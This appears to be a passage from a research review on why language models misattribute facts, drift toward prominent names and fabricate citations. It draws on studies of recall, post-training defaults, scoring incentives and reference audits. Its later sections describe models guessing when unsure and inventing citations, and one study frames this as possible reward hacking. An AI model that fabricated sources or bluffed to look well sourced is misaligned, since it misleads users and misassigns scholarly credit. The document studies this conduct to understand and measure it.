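The best evidence that models store facts they fail to produce comes from a much larger test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is one it stored but cannot retrieve.

In the storage test, the model received the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and had to supply the missing name or detail. The fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts, either when continuing the text or when answering a question placed at the end. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the text, covering two wordings and both directions. It counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

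GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed the recall test on 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. For the strongest models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 points in recall.

This weakens the frequency view's assumption that a model gets obscure things wrong because it has stored nothing useful about them. It also suggests another explanation for the link Kandpal and colleagues found between repetition and accuracy. Repetition may help a large model retrieve a fact more than it helps the model store it. Older and smaller models store less, so the frequency view may describe them better.

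The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly, so a model that answered three still counted as failing. The facts also all came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. Models may still not have stored the facts in a paper that nobody has cited. The figures also don't show what the models answered instead, so we can't use them to determine whether a better-known fact interfered with recall.

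The direction of a question also affects whether a model can answer it. A model may be able to answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Attribution questions usually run in this harder direction, from a quotation or paper to a person. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at producing the answers to reversed questions but no worse at picking the answers from a list, which suggests that the models had stored the facts.

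When a fact can be stated in two directions, fame affects which one a language model accepts more easily. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He et al., 2025) tested relationships that hold both ways, such as being spouses or siblings. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 accepted the statement that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not the equivalent statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

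He and colleagues counted names in an open 11-terabyte collection of training text made for the OLMo models. They then compared pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other no more than about 1,000 times. These are the shares of true facts that the 32-billion-weight version accepted when asked a yes-or-no question:

| Relationship | Frequent name first | Rare name first |
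|---|---|---|
| Married | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Siblings | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twin towns | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Share a border | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference for borders could easily be due to chance. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference for any of the relationships. He and colleagues suspect that famous people tend to come first in the sentences models learn from. But these figures cover only true statements, so a model that was more likely to answer "yes" when a famous name came first, whether or not the statement was true, would produce a similar pattern.

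A model that accepts "A is married to B" but rejects "B is married to A" has probably stored the marriage. Again, the model fails to access the fact, and this too can happen without a competing fact.

### When an association beats a known fact

Researchers had already noticed that familiar names can lead a model away from the question it was asked. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one statement follows from another. "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that Bush is a politician from Texas, although he is one. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept a false inference when they already judged the conclusion true.

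McKenna and colleagues then replaced the names in valid inferences, which should have made no difference. GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of the inferences with the original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worst with common names. Since neither had gone through post-training, the effect must come from the original training on text.

The models also had a separate bias toward more common wording. When placeholders replaced the names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference from a rarer phrase to a more common one as a false inference in the other direction.

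Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general framework in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their framework, a "key" is any feature of a prompt that suggests what the task is. A shortcut key is one that occurs with a wrong answer in training text more often than the proper key occurs with the right answer. For example, if someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, the short distance is a shortcut key that suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

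In outline, their main theorem is

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(right answer) ≳ (frequency of the shortcut pairing ÷ frequency of the right pairing) × (confidence in the shortcut answer ÷ confidence in the right answer)

Hu and colleagues define the shortcut pairing as the more frequent one. They assume that the model is at least as confident along the shortcut and that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates. Together, the definition and assumptions come close to stating the theorem's conclusion, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

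Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question names two people, gives a description that fits both and adds one fact that rules out one of them. In one, the options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the question is which theoretical physicist delivered the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. If a model chooses Einstein, the description "theoretical physicist" has outweighed the condition about the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers asked models whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did.

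Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2, both with little or no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning chose wrongly 24% of the time, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors. Some of the correct separate answers were surely lucky, since random guessing would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. But both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors for any combination, so a simple lack of knowledge explains few of these mistakes.

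The results so far support overshadowing, but Hu and colleagues also tested whether fame explained the errors and found that it did not. They scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. If fame had no effect, the wrong candidate should also have been more famous in about 61% of the errors, and in a larger share if models favoured famous scientists. The actual share was between 45% and 57%. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning erred on 8% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous and on 14% of the others.

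A likely reason is that models remember facts about famous people better and can therefore rule them out more easily. Nearly every model has learned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, for example. The results from the separate questions fit this explanation. In all eight combinations, when a model got only one of the two right, it chose wrongly more often if it had missed the fact about the wrong candidate than if it had missed the fact about the right one. Better memory for famous people creates drift when a model has to produce a name itself, but here it seems to have helped models avoid famous wrong answers.

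Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution, role or field. The name most strongly tied to a question's wording need not be the most famous one. In one question that every combination got wrong, the models chose the chemist Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna, who is also well known. This difference between association and fame may also help explain why the wrong directors GPT-3.5 named could be connected to the film yet less prominent than the right ones. The scientist questions supply both names, however, so they cannot show which names a model would produce unprompted.

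### Errors about well-known subjects

Overshadowing should be most common for well-known subjects, because models have learned strong associations with them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing errors according to how much they depended on the subject of the question.

A model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, which is false but based on a real connection between Obama and the city. If the same model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, it probably has no information about her. Cheang and colleagues call the Obama error "associated" and the Johnston error "unassociated".

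To tell them apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They then measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Of 12,293 responses from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 7,381 were unassociated errors and 1,406 were associated errors. The mix changed greatly with the page views of the subject:

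| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Obscure subjects still produce far more errors, but errors about well-known subjects more often come from what the model has learned about the subject. These associated errors make up about 29% of all errors for the best-known group of subjects, compared with 1% for the most obscure. The true share may be larger because the cutoff is strict, since many correct answers must themselves depend on the subject less than the average correct answer does.

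Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Both depended on the same parts of the network, and the signals passing from the subject to the answer were about equally strong. By a late layer of Llama 3, the internal states behind correct answers had diverged to an average similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means pointing the same way. Those behind associated errors had diverged just as much, while those behind unassociated errors stayed more alike, at about 0.5. This would be expected if unassociated errors come from something like the shared blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

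This makes associated errors hard to catch. Cheang and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rank a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3, the best detector that read the model's internal states scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. The probability the model gave to its answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, so filtering by confidence would barely help with associated errors. After being trained to decline on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new ones, but the same training on associated errors led it to decline only 33% of new ones.

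These results come from two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and they measure the popularity of the subject, not of the wrong answer. They show that an error about a well-known subject like Obama is more likely to be based on a real association, but they don't show that the wrong answer tends to be a more famous city.

An older study, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that popularity shapes errors in this way. It examined facts that Llama 2 7B got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field, it wrote that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

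The study sorted about 200 such failures into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant text, and compared subjects in four bands of popularity. Each band had between 26 and 28 wrong entities, a little over half of its failures. If strong associations were displacing the right answers, wrong entities might be more common for the best-known subjects. But with only about 50 failures in each band, the study could easily miss a moderate difference. It also counted associated and unassociated wrong entities together, so a rise in one could have offset a fall in the other.

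Jiang and colleagues also tracked how the right answer ranked across the model's layers. It ranked first at an intermediate layer in 78% of cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 31% of cases where it failed. In that 31%, later layers suppressed the right answer, much as overshadowing predicts. In most failures, the right answer never ranked first. This suggests that competition between answers causes some of the failures but probably not most of them.

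Their detector tracks how the chosen answer's probability changes from layer to layer, and it distinguished correct from failed responses with 88% accuracy. That looks much better than Cheang and colleagues' result on associated errors. However, nearly half of the failures in the hand-sorted sample were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which are presumably easier than plausible wrong names to distinguish from correct answers.

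### Whether a hint brings back the right answer

Unlike the frequency view, this view implies that models can recover the right answer, and much of the evidence suggests that they often can. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning before answering let models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. In the scientist test, more reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 37% to 11%. It hardly helped GPT-5.2 (12% to 10%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse.

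Hints can also help a model that hasn't learned the answer, by narrowing the choice. In the earlier example, where author A wrote half of the papers on a topic, telling the model that A did not write a particular paper doubles its chance of guessing the true author, from 1% to 2%. A fair test should therefore also give hints on questions the model cannot have learned the answer to, such as who wrote papers published after its training data end. An improvement is evidence of a stored fact only if it is larger than the improvement on those questions.

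It would be easy to test the Kaplan error this way by leaving "Scaling Laws" out of the title and asking DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper on how inductive bias influences scaling. If it then named Tay, and similar hints helped much less with papers it had never seen, overshadowing would be the better explanation. If it named another prolific researcher in the field, its original answer was probably a guess too.

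If overshadowing explains drift, we should also find that the wrong names a hint can correct are more prominent, relative to the right answers, than those no hint can correct. The scientist test comes closest to checking this because it measures both fame and whether the model had the relevant facts. In that test, the famous candidates were easier to reject.

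## The view that later training, not frequency, picks the default answer

The frequency and overshadowing views both trace drift to the text a model first learns from. On the post-training view, that text makes many answers available, but later training determines which one the model gives by default and how readily it answers when it lacks the information.

The claim about whom a model names is separate from the claim about how often it makes something up, because a model could change in one respect without changing in the other. The evidence on naming comes mostly from questions with no wrong answer, and studies of fabrication don't record which names the models gave.

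### One answer where hundreds would do

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each request eight times, in separate conversations. Hundreds of trees would have been acceptable, but 95% of the answers were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. The top answer's share was at least 80% in 28 categories and averaged 63% across all categories. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

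Answers from the 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set, so small or unusual models do not explain the agreement. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common one. For example, 95% of the inventors named other than Edison were Tesla.

People also have favourites, so Parikh compared the models with published lists that US undergraduates made around 2004, naming as many members of a category as they could. Parikh treated the first item on each list as that person's answer. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories, and the top answer made up 69% of model answers on average, compared with 36% of human ones. For trees, only 31% of people started with oak. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. The clearest exception was countries,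 where 66% of people named the United States first and the models named it twice in 820 answers. The students were a narrow group and their task was somewhat different, although a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

The models' top answer in a category is usually not the most common word. Parikh compared the answers with word counts from several large collections of text and found that the top answer was the most frequent of the words models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in English, but when models named a vegetable, they chose "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. A program that drew from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would give the models' top answer 12% of the time on average, while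 the models gave it 63% of the time.

More common words still tended to be given as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of about 0.30 within categories. Parikh concludes that frequency affects which answers are available and that something else determines which one the model gives.

### Common words are not the same as likely answers

There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that a language model doesn't learn word frequencies in isolation. People write "potato" in recipes and shopping lists, where nobody is giving an example of a vegetable. The answer to "Name a vegetable" depends on how often each word follows similar wording, which a plain word count doesn't measure. Plain counts also combine a word's different meanings. Parikh argues that this favours the frequency explanation, but it could just as easily count against it. "File" is a common word for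 reasons unrelated to tools, so it could outrank "hammer" in a word count without being a more likely example of a tool.

Parikh's own tests of base models support this reply. For each category, Parikh took the models' six or so most common answers and computed the probability each base model assigned to them after a plain question. The base models ranked the shared top answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so most of the shared answers already ranked first before post-training. Some base models may have learned these answers from chatbot answers on the web, but for the models Parikh tested, word counts clearly understate how much the original training explains.

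The second reply is that "oak" is a valid choice and displaces no correct answer, so there is no drift to measure. If these defaults favour well-known things, that is at most selection skew. The census shows that models have strong defaults, but a model asked who wrote a particular paper can use the title and may behave quite differently.

The results for people's names should be interpreted with extra care because the one-word limit affected them. With the limit, 59% of the painters named were Picasso. Without it, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose surname alone takes two words. For trees and flowers, removing the limit hardly changed the top answer's share.

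### Which stage narrows the answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning often follow. Parikh tested three open series of models whose developers publish a version from every stage. These are the shares of answers that matched the top answer of the 105 models:

| Series | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
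|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest increase in all three. Part of that increase arises because the base models often continue the text instead of answering, which lowers their scores. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, and in OLMo 3.1 32B the comparison shows that fine-tuning mostly made existing favourites more dominant. The shared top answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but its average share of the candidates' probability rose from 44% to 58%.

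"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never picked it in 199 valid answers, but after fine-tuning it became the most common choice, at 14%. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, an invented tool for generating random words returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described. But Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples, so the link is only a correlation. Preference tuning then cut the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The two smaller series never produced the word in 50 attempts at each stage.

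Two DeepSeek models also show that later training can change defaults. Versions V3-0324 and V3.2 share the same original base, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. Some of the 40 differences are probably noise, because when a model's eight answers vary, which one is most common depends partly on chance.

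Post-training can greatly narrow a model's choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of the responses gave the same option, and for some prompts the gap in the model's scores amounted to a more than millionfold difference in probability. The paper attributes this to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can have too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset. How much post-training narrows a model's answers therefore seems to depend on developers' choices.

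### Whether human raters favour familiar answers

Post-training might favour familiar names in particular because of preference tuning, in which human raters judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. (A different team proposed the law of overshadowing.) They draw on psychology experiments in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read statements more truthful.

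Zhang and colleagues model the reward that an answer earns as

reward = true quality + α × log P(answer) + noise

where P(answer) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer, a stand-in for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers. To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset called HelpSteer. Raters had marked the two answers in each pair as equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

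Preference tuning usually also penalises a model for moving too far from its base version. If β is the strength of that penalty, the tuned model's probabilities for equally good answers become proportional to

P(answer)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than 1, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2, and author A's share of the guesses in the earlier example of 100 papers would rise from 50% to 98%.

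That would produce strong drift, but only if raters treated the wrong name as equally good. Raters who look up the answer will mark down a false attribution to a famous author, but those who don't may never notice that it's false, and may even find it more convincing than the correct one.

It's also unclear whether the bias applies to names. The estimate of α comes from whole answers, so raters may have preferred familiar phrasing rather than familiar names. Typicality bias should take effect during preference tuning, but in Parikh's three series most of the narrowing came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Raters' tastes could still affect fine-tuning indirectly if developers use preference-tuned models to write the examples.

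The bias amplifies whatever answers were already likely under the base model, so even a strong bias does not replace frequency as an explanation. It would explain how a common name with a moderate advantage could become a near-certain answer.

### The answers that models don't choose

If post-training only chooses among available answers, models should still be able to produce the others, and in some cases they can. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When they instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states along with their probabilities, the average over ten attempts closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text. The divergence between the two was 0.12, where 0 would be an exact match.

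Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well, and sometimes better. But asking for something unusual can replace one default answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested whether models can produce the answers they rarely choose. They used puzzles in which a model assigns five items to five values under rules that leave two, four or six correct solutions, and they stated in the prompt that any correct solution was acceptable. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58–72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen evenly. Pairs of models from different developers had the same most common solution on 63–81% of puzzles,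 which is roughly two or more times the rate expected by chance.

Word frequency can hardly explain these favourites, because the items had labels like E1 and V1. The models often behaved as if they started with the item that had the fewest possible values, tried values in the order listed and stopped at the first complete solution. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values, the share of answers matching the solution this procedure would now find rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Telling the models to choose at random made almost no difference.

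Models can sometimes find answers that they rarely give by default. Some solutions appeared in only 4–10% of answers when the models could give any solution. When extra clues ruled out every other solution, the models found the remaining one 95–100% of the time on average. On logic puzzles in ordinary language, they succeeded 77–100% of the time with clues, and found rare solutions about as reliably as the ones they gave most often.

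The comparison with attribution is loose, because a model can work out a puzzle's solution from the clues but must have stored the name of an obscure paper's author, as it had many of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. The puzzle results also can't show that post-training created the favourites, because Hou and Tang did not test a base model. In the one series where they compared stages, the version with only supervised fine-tuning already had strong favourites and found the other solutions almost every time it got clues.

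Reasoning before answering helped models recall stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, but it doesn't seem to widen their choices. Of 25 models in the census that could answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

### Why guessing pays

The census, typicality bias and the puzzles are all about which answer a model chooses. The post-training view also covers how often a model answers when it doesn't know.

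Many tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing therefore never scores worse than declining. If a model gives Churchill a 30% chance of being the source of a quotation, answering "Churchill" earns 0.3 points on average, and declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining. The tenth could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains false statements.

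Their solution is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means that a wrong answer costs 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means that it costs 9. At 75% the cost is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake. With that penalty, the guess at Churchill would score −1.8 on average, so the model should decline.

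*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the same case. It argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much any developer's training rewards guessing. Kang and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support, because their model guessed or declined depending on how the rewards treated a refusal. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI charts in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

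Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also reduces some common misconceptions that models learn from their training text. It might therefore correct some popular misattributions, such as crediting Plato with Santayana's line about war, while encouraging guesses about less familiar quotations.

The penalty formula concerns how often a model should answer and treats all wrong names alike. But right-or-wrong grading also affects whom a model names, because it rewards always giving the most likely candidate (author A in the example of the 100 papers). For other questions, the most likely candidate might be an obscure person with a strong connection to the topic.

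### What happens when users ask for citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training encourages fabricated references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced to someone who doesn't check. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

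The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with few citations, and a third had no correct citation at all. The twelve open models came from three series, each with a base model and three later stages. Every model answered each question under several instructions, including one that asked for at least two citations. These are the estimated shares of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

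| Models | No extra instruction | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Base models rarely cited anything, so their fall doesn't show that they are more careful. The OLMo 2 base model included a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished version.

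Naboulsi later added three models, which reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated citations in 48% of its answers without extra instructions and in 72% when asked for citations. The increase among post-trained models stayed at about 40 points, which makes it the more dependable result.

The exact rates are less certain. An AI judge checked many of the citations, and the checking process caught 78% of the fabrications in a sample that Naboulsi had labelled by hand. The original plan was to accept database matches without a second check, but many of those matches turned out to be wrong. That plan would have given a difference of 33.5 points for the twelve models.

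Longer answers do not explain the effect. When the instruction asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of their answers, compared with 74% when it asked for citations. But some of the increase comes from citing more works, since an answer was counted if it contained even one fabricated citation.

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure but real works, where models should be most prone to bluffing. Fabrication on questions about these works rose from about 5% in base models to 57% in the final versions, but it also rose sharply for well-known works. The extra increase for obscure works was small enough to be due to chance. In a larger analysis of fifteen models, the estimated increase was slightly smaller for obscure works than for well-known ones. That analysis had an 83% chance of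 detecting an effect of the predicted size at the usual significance threshold, so the null result is moderately good evidence against the prediction.

Reward hacking could explain these results, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply citations without being able to look them up will invent some. As in the census, most of the change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

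The study does not show whom the fabricated citations credited, since that would require an audit of the names. One part of it bears indirectly on which names a reward might favour. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on visible features of citations, such as their number and how plausible the author names looked. The program scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity. The plausibility of the names seemed to add almost nothing, but 856 of the 904 pairs in that comparison were ties.

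### How more guessing could become drift

A model that guesses more often will usually make more false attributions, but they won't necessarily drift more toward prominent authors. If it guesses authors in proportion to how many papers they wrote, the papers it wrongly credits to a prominent author are balanced by that author's papers it credits to others. Post-training would increase drift if it also concentrated the guesses on the most likely name, which the census makes plausible.

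Ni and colleagues' results give this idea mixed support. The wrong birthplaces clustered in a few locations, as expected with a strong default, but the models had no default answer for film directors.

The most direct test would be to ask every version in an open series, such as OLMo, the same attribution questions and compare the prominence of the wrong and right names. The comparison should use only questions that both the base model and the later version get wrong, because post-training can also change which questions a model answers. If the later version's wrong names were more prominent than the base model's, post-training would be adding to the drift. If they were equally prominent, post-training would mainly be making the model guess more often.

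## Who receives credit in fabricated and mistaken attributions

When language models fabricate references, many of the authors they name do not seem to exist. Those who do exist tend to have published considerably more than authors named in real references in the same field. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in a very large study, but the way they matched names to people may explain part of each. The evidence of skew is stronger when models suggest real references or recommend real scholars, where their choices clearly favor the well known.

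### Counting fabricated references

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before or without journal publication, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The team searched two large databases for each cited title, then searched Google Scholar for the missing ones.

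A title that nobody can find isn't necessarily a model's invention. Databases have gaps, software misreads reference lists, and people cited nonexistent works before chatbots existed. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a "ghost reference" that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. The reference credits two real scholars, Williamson and Piattoeva, who have written on roughly the same topic.

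The share of untraceable references was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and the increase as fabrication. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting to the end of the year gives about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025 across these four sources.

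Two checks support the estimate. Eight students searched the web for 100 untraceable references from each source, and the share they judged fabricated agreed with the calculation. Fabrication was also more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). Many papers contained a few fabricated references each, so a small number of careless authors cannot account for them.

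This design cannot identify which individual references a model made up. Instead, each untraceable reference gets a probability of being fabricated:

p = increase ÷ (increase + earlier error rate)

If the earlier error rate were 0.3% and the increase 0.4%, p would be about 57%. Zhao and colleagues then estimated what fabricated references look like on average, using the untraceable references from before ChatGPT to correct for ordinary errors.

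### Invented names and prolific ones

The analysis of credit covered only arXiv papers and references that gave authors' full names. It compared fabricated references with real ones from papers in the same month and subfield. Authors in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than their counterparts in real references.

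Since publications rose by more than citations, the matched authors had about 6% fewer citations per paper. The bias is therefore toward prolific authors rather than those whose individual papers are unusually highly cited. The frequency view would predict this, because each paper adds another mention of its author's name to the training text.

Fabricated references also named men more often, by 6.4 percentage points. The relative increase was 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. Some of this increase may reflect the same preference for established researchers, because long-established researchers in the fields on arXiv are more often men. The study inferred gender from first names, which is error-prone for individuals but reasonable for averages over a sample this large.

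Invented names also follow patterns. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that models produce sets of fictional experts who tend to appear together, and that each family of models has its own sets. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" especially often, according to 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Such a name can recur without any real person gaining credit. Some of these names already appear as authors in scholarly databases, where a matching program could mistake them for real researchers. *The Ghost Couple* also acknowledges that the models may have picked up some of the names from real people.

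### Whether the matching creates the result

A prolific author is easier to match by accident, so fabricated attributions could skew toward prominent authors even if a model made up names at random.

Suppose a field has 90 authors with 10 papers each and 10 authors with 100 papers each. The average author has 19 papers. A matching program looks up each made-up name and accepts a person of that name who has written on the topic. Someone with 100 papers has roughly ten times as many chances to qualify as someone with 10. If accidental matches are proportional to output, the matched authors average about 57 papers:

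(900 × 10 + 1,000 × 100) ÷ 1,900 ≈ 57

An average of 57 is three times the average for the field, even though no author was favoured. If researchers spread their citations evenly over all 1,900 papers, the authors they cite would also average 57. Comparing fabricated references with real ones therefore cancels this effect, if both go through the same matching.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they collected all papers under every name in both groups, then kept only those close in topic to the paper containing the reference. They counted an author as real if at least one paper remained. The results were similar when they made the cutoff for closeness slightly stricter or looser.

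The groups could still differ in a subtler way. A real reference points to a paper that is itself in the database under its author's name and is usually close in topic to the paper that cites it. The reference can therefore be matched to the very paper it cites, which is impossible for a fabricated reference because no such paper exists. The supplement does not mention removing the cited paper before matching.

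This could matter a lot if many authors have only one paper on a topic. Suppose that 22 of 100 authors have no close paper apart from the cited one, while the other 78 have ten more each. Real references match all 100. In the worst case, fabricated references naming the same 100 people match only the 78. The match rate falls by 22%, and because the study compares publications on a logarithmic scale, the matched authors seem about 54% more productive. Both numbers are close to the reported ones, even though the same people received credit in both groups.

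The true effect is probably smaller, since a person's only paper on a topic will often be close enough to match a fabricated reference too. Even so, neither the 22.2% nor the 68.8% can be taken at face value. Repeating the comparison without the cited paper in each real author's record would show how much of the difference remains.

Shared names are another difficulty. The matching treats everyone called Wei Zhang who works on similar topics as one very productive person. This also happens with real references, so it matters only if models invent common names more often than those names occur in real references. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), Chinese names, which are especially hard to tell apart in the Latin alphabet, made up 17.3% of the wrong author names and 16.2% of the names in the dataset, which is somewhat reassuring. But for some groups, the models used fewer distinct names than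 the literature contains, which would make common names even more common.

On arXiv, the last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues found that even the valid references in these papers leaned toward more productive and more highly cited authors. They suggest that models supplied many of those references too. This is plausible, but newcomers may cite famous people more often whether or not they use a model, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

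This finding about valid references avoids the main matching problem because both sides of the comparison cite real papers. That makes it better evidence of a bias toward prominence than the headline figures, but the bias it shows is selection skew, not drift. Showing that fabrication adds to the bias would require comparing the fabricated and valid references within the same paper.

### Real papers with the wrong authors

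Zhao and colleagues checked titles, so they would usually have counted a real paper with the wrong authors as valid, even though this is the error that takes credit from one identifiable person and gives it to another. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count such errors along with citations to nonexistent works in *Phantom References*, their audit of peer-reviewed conference papers.

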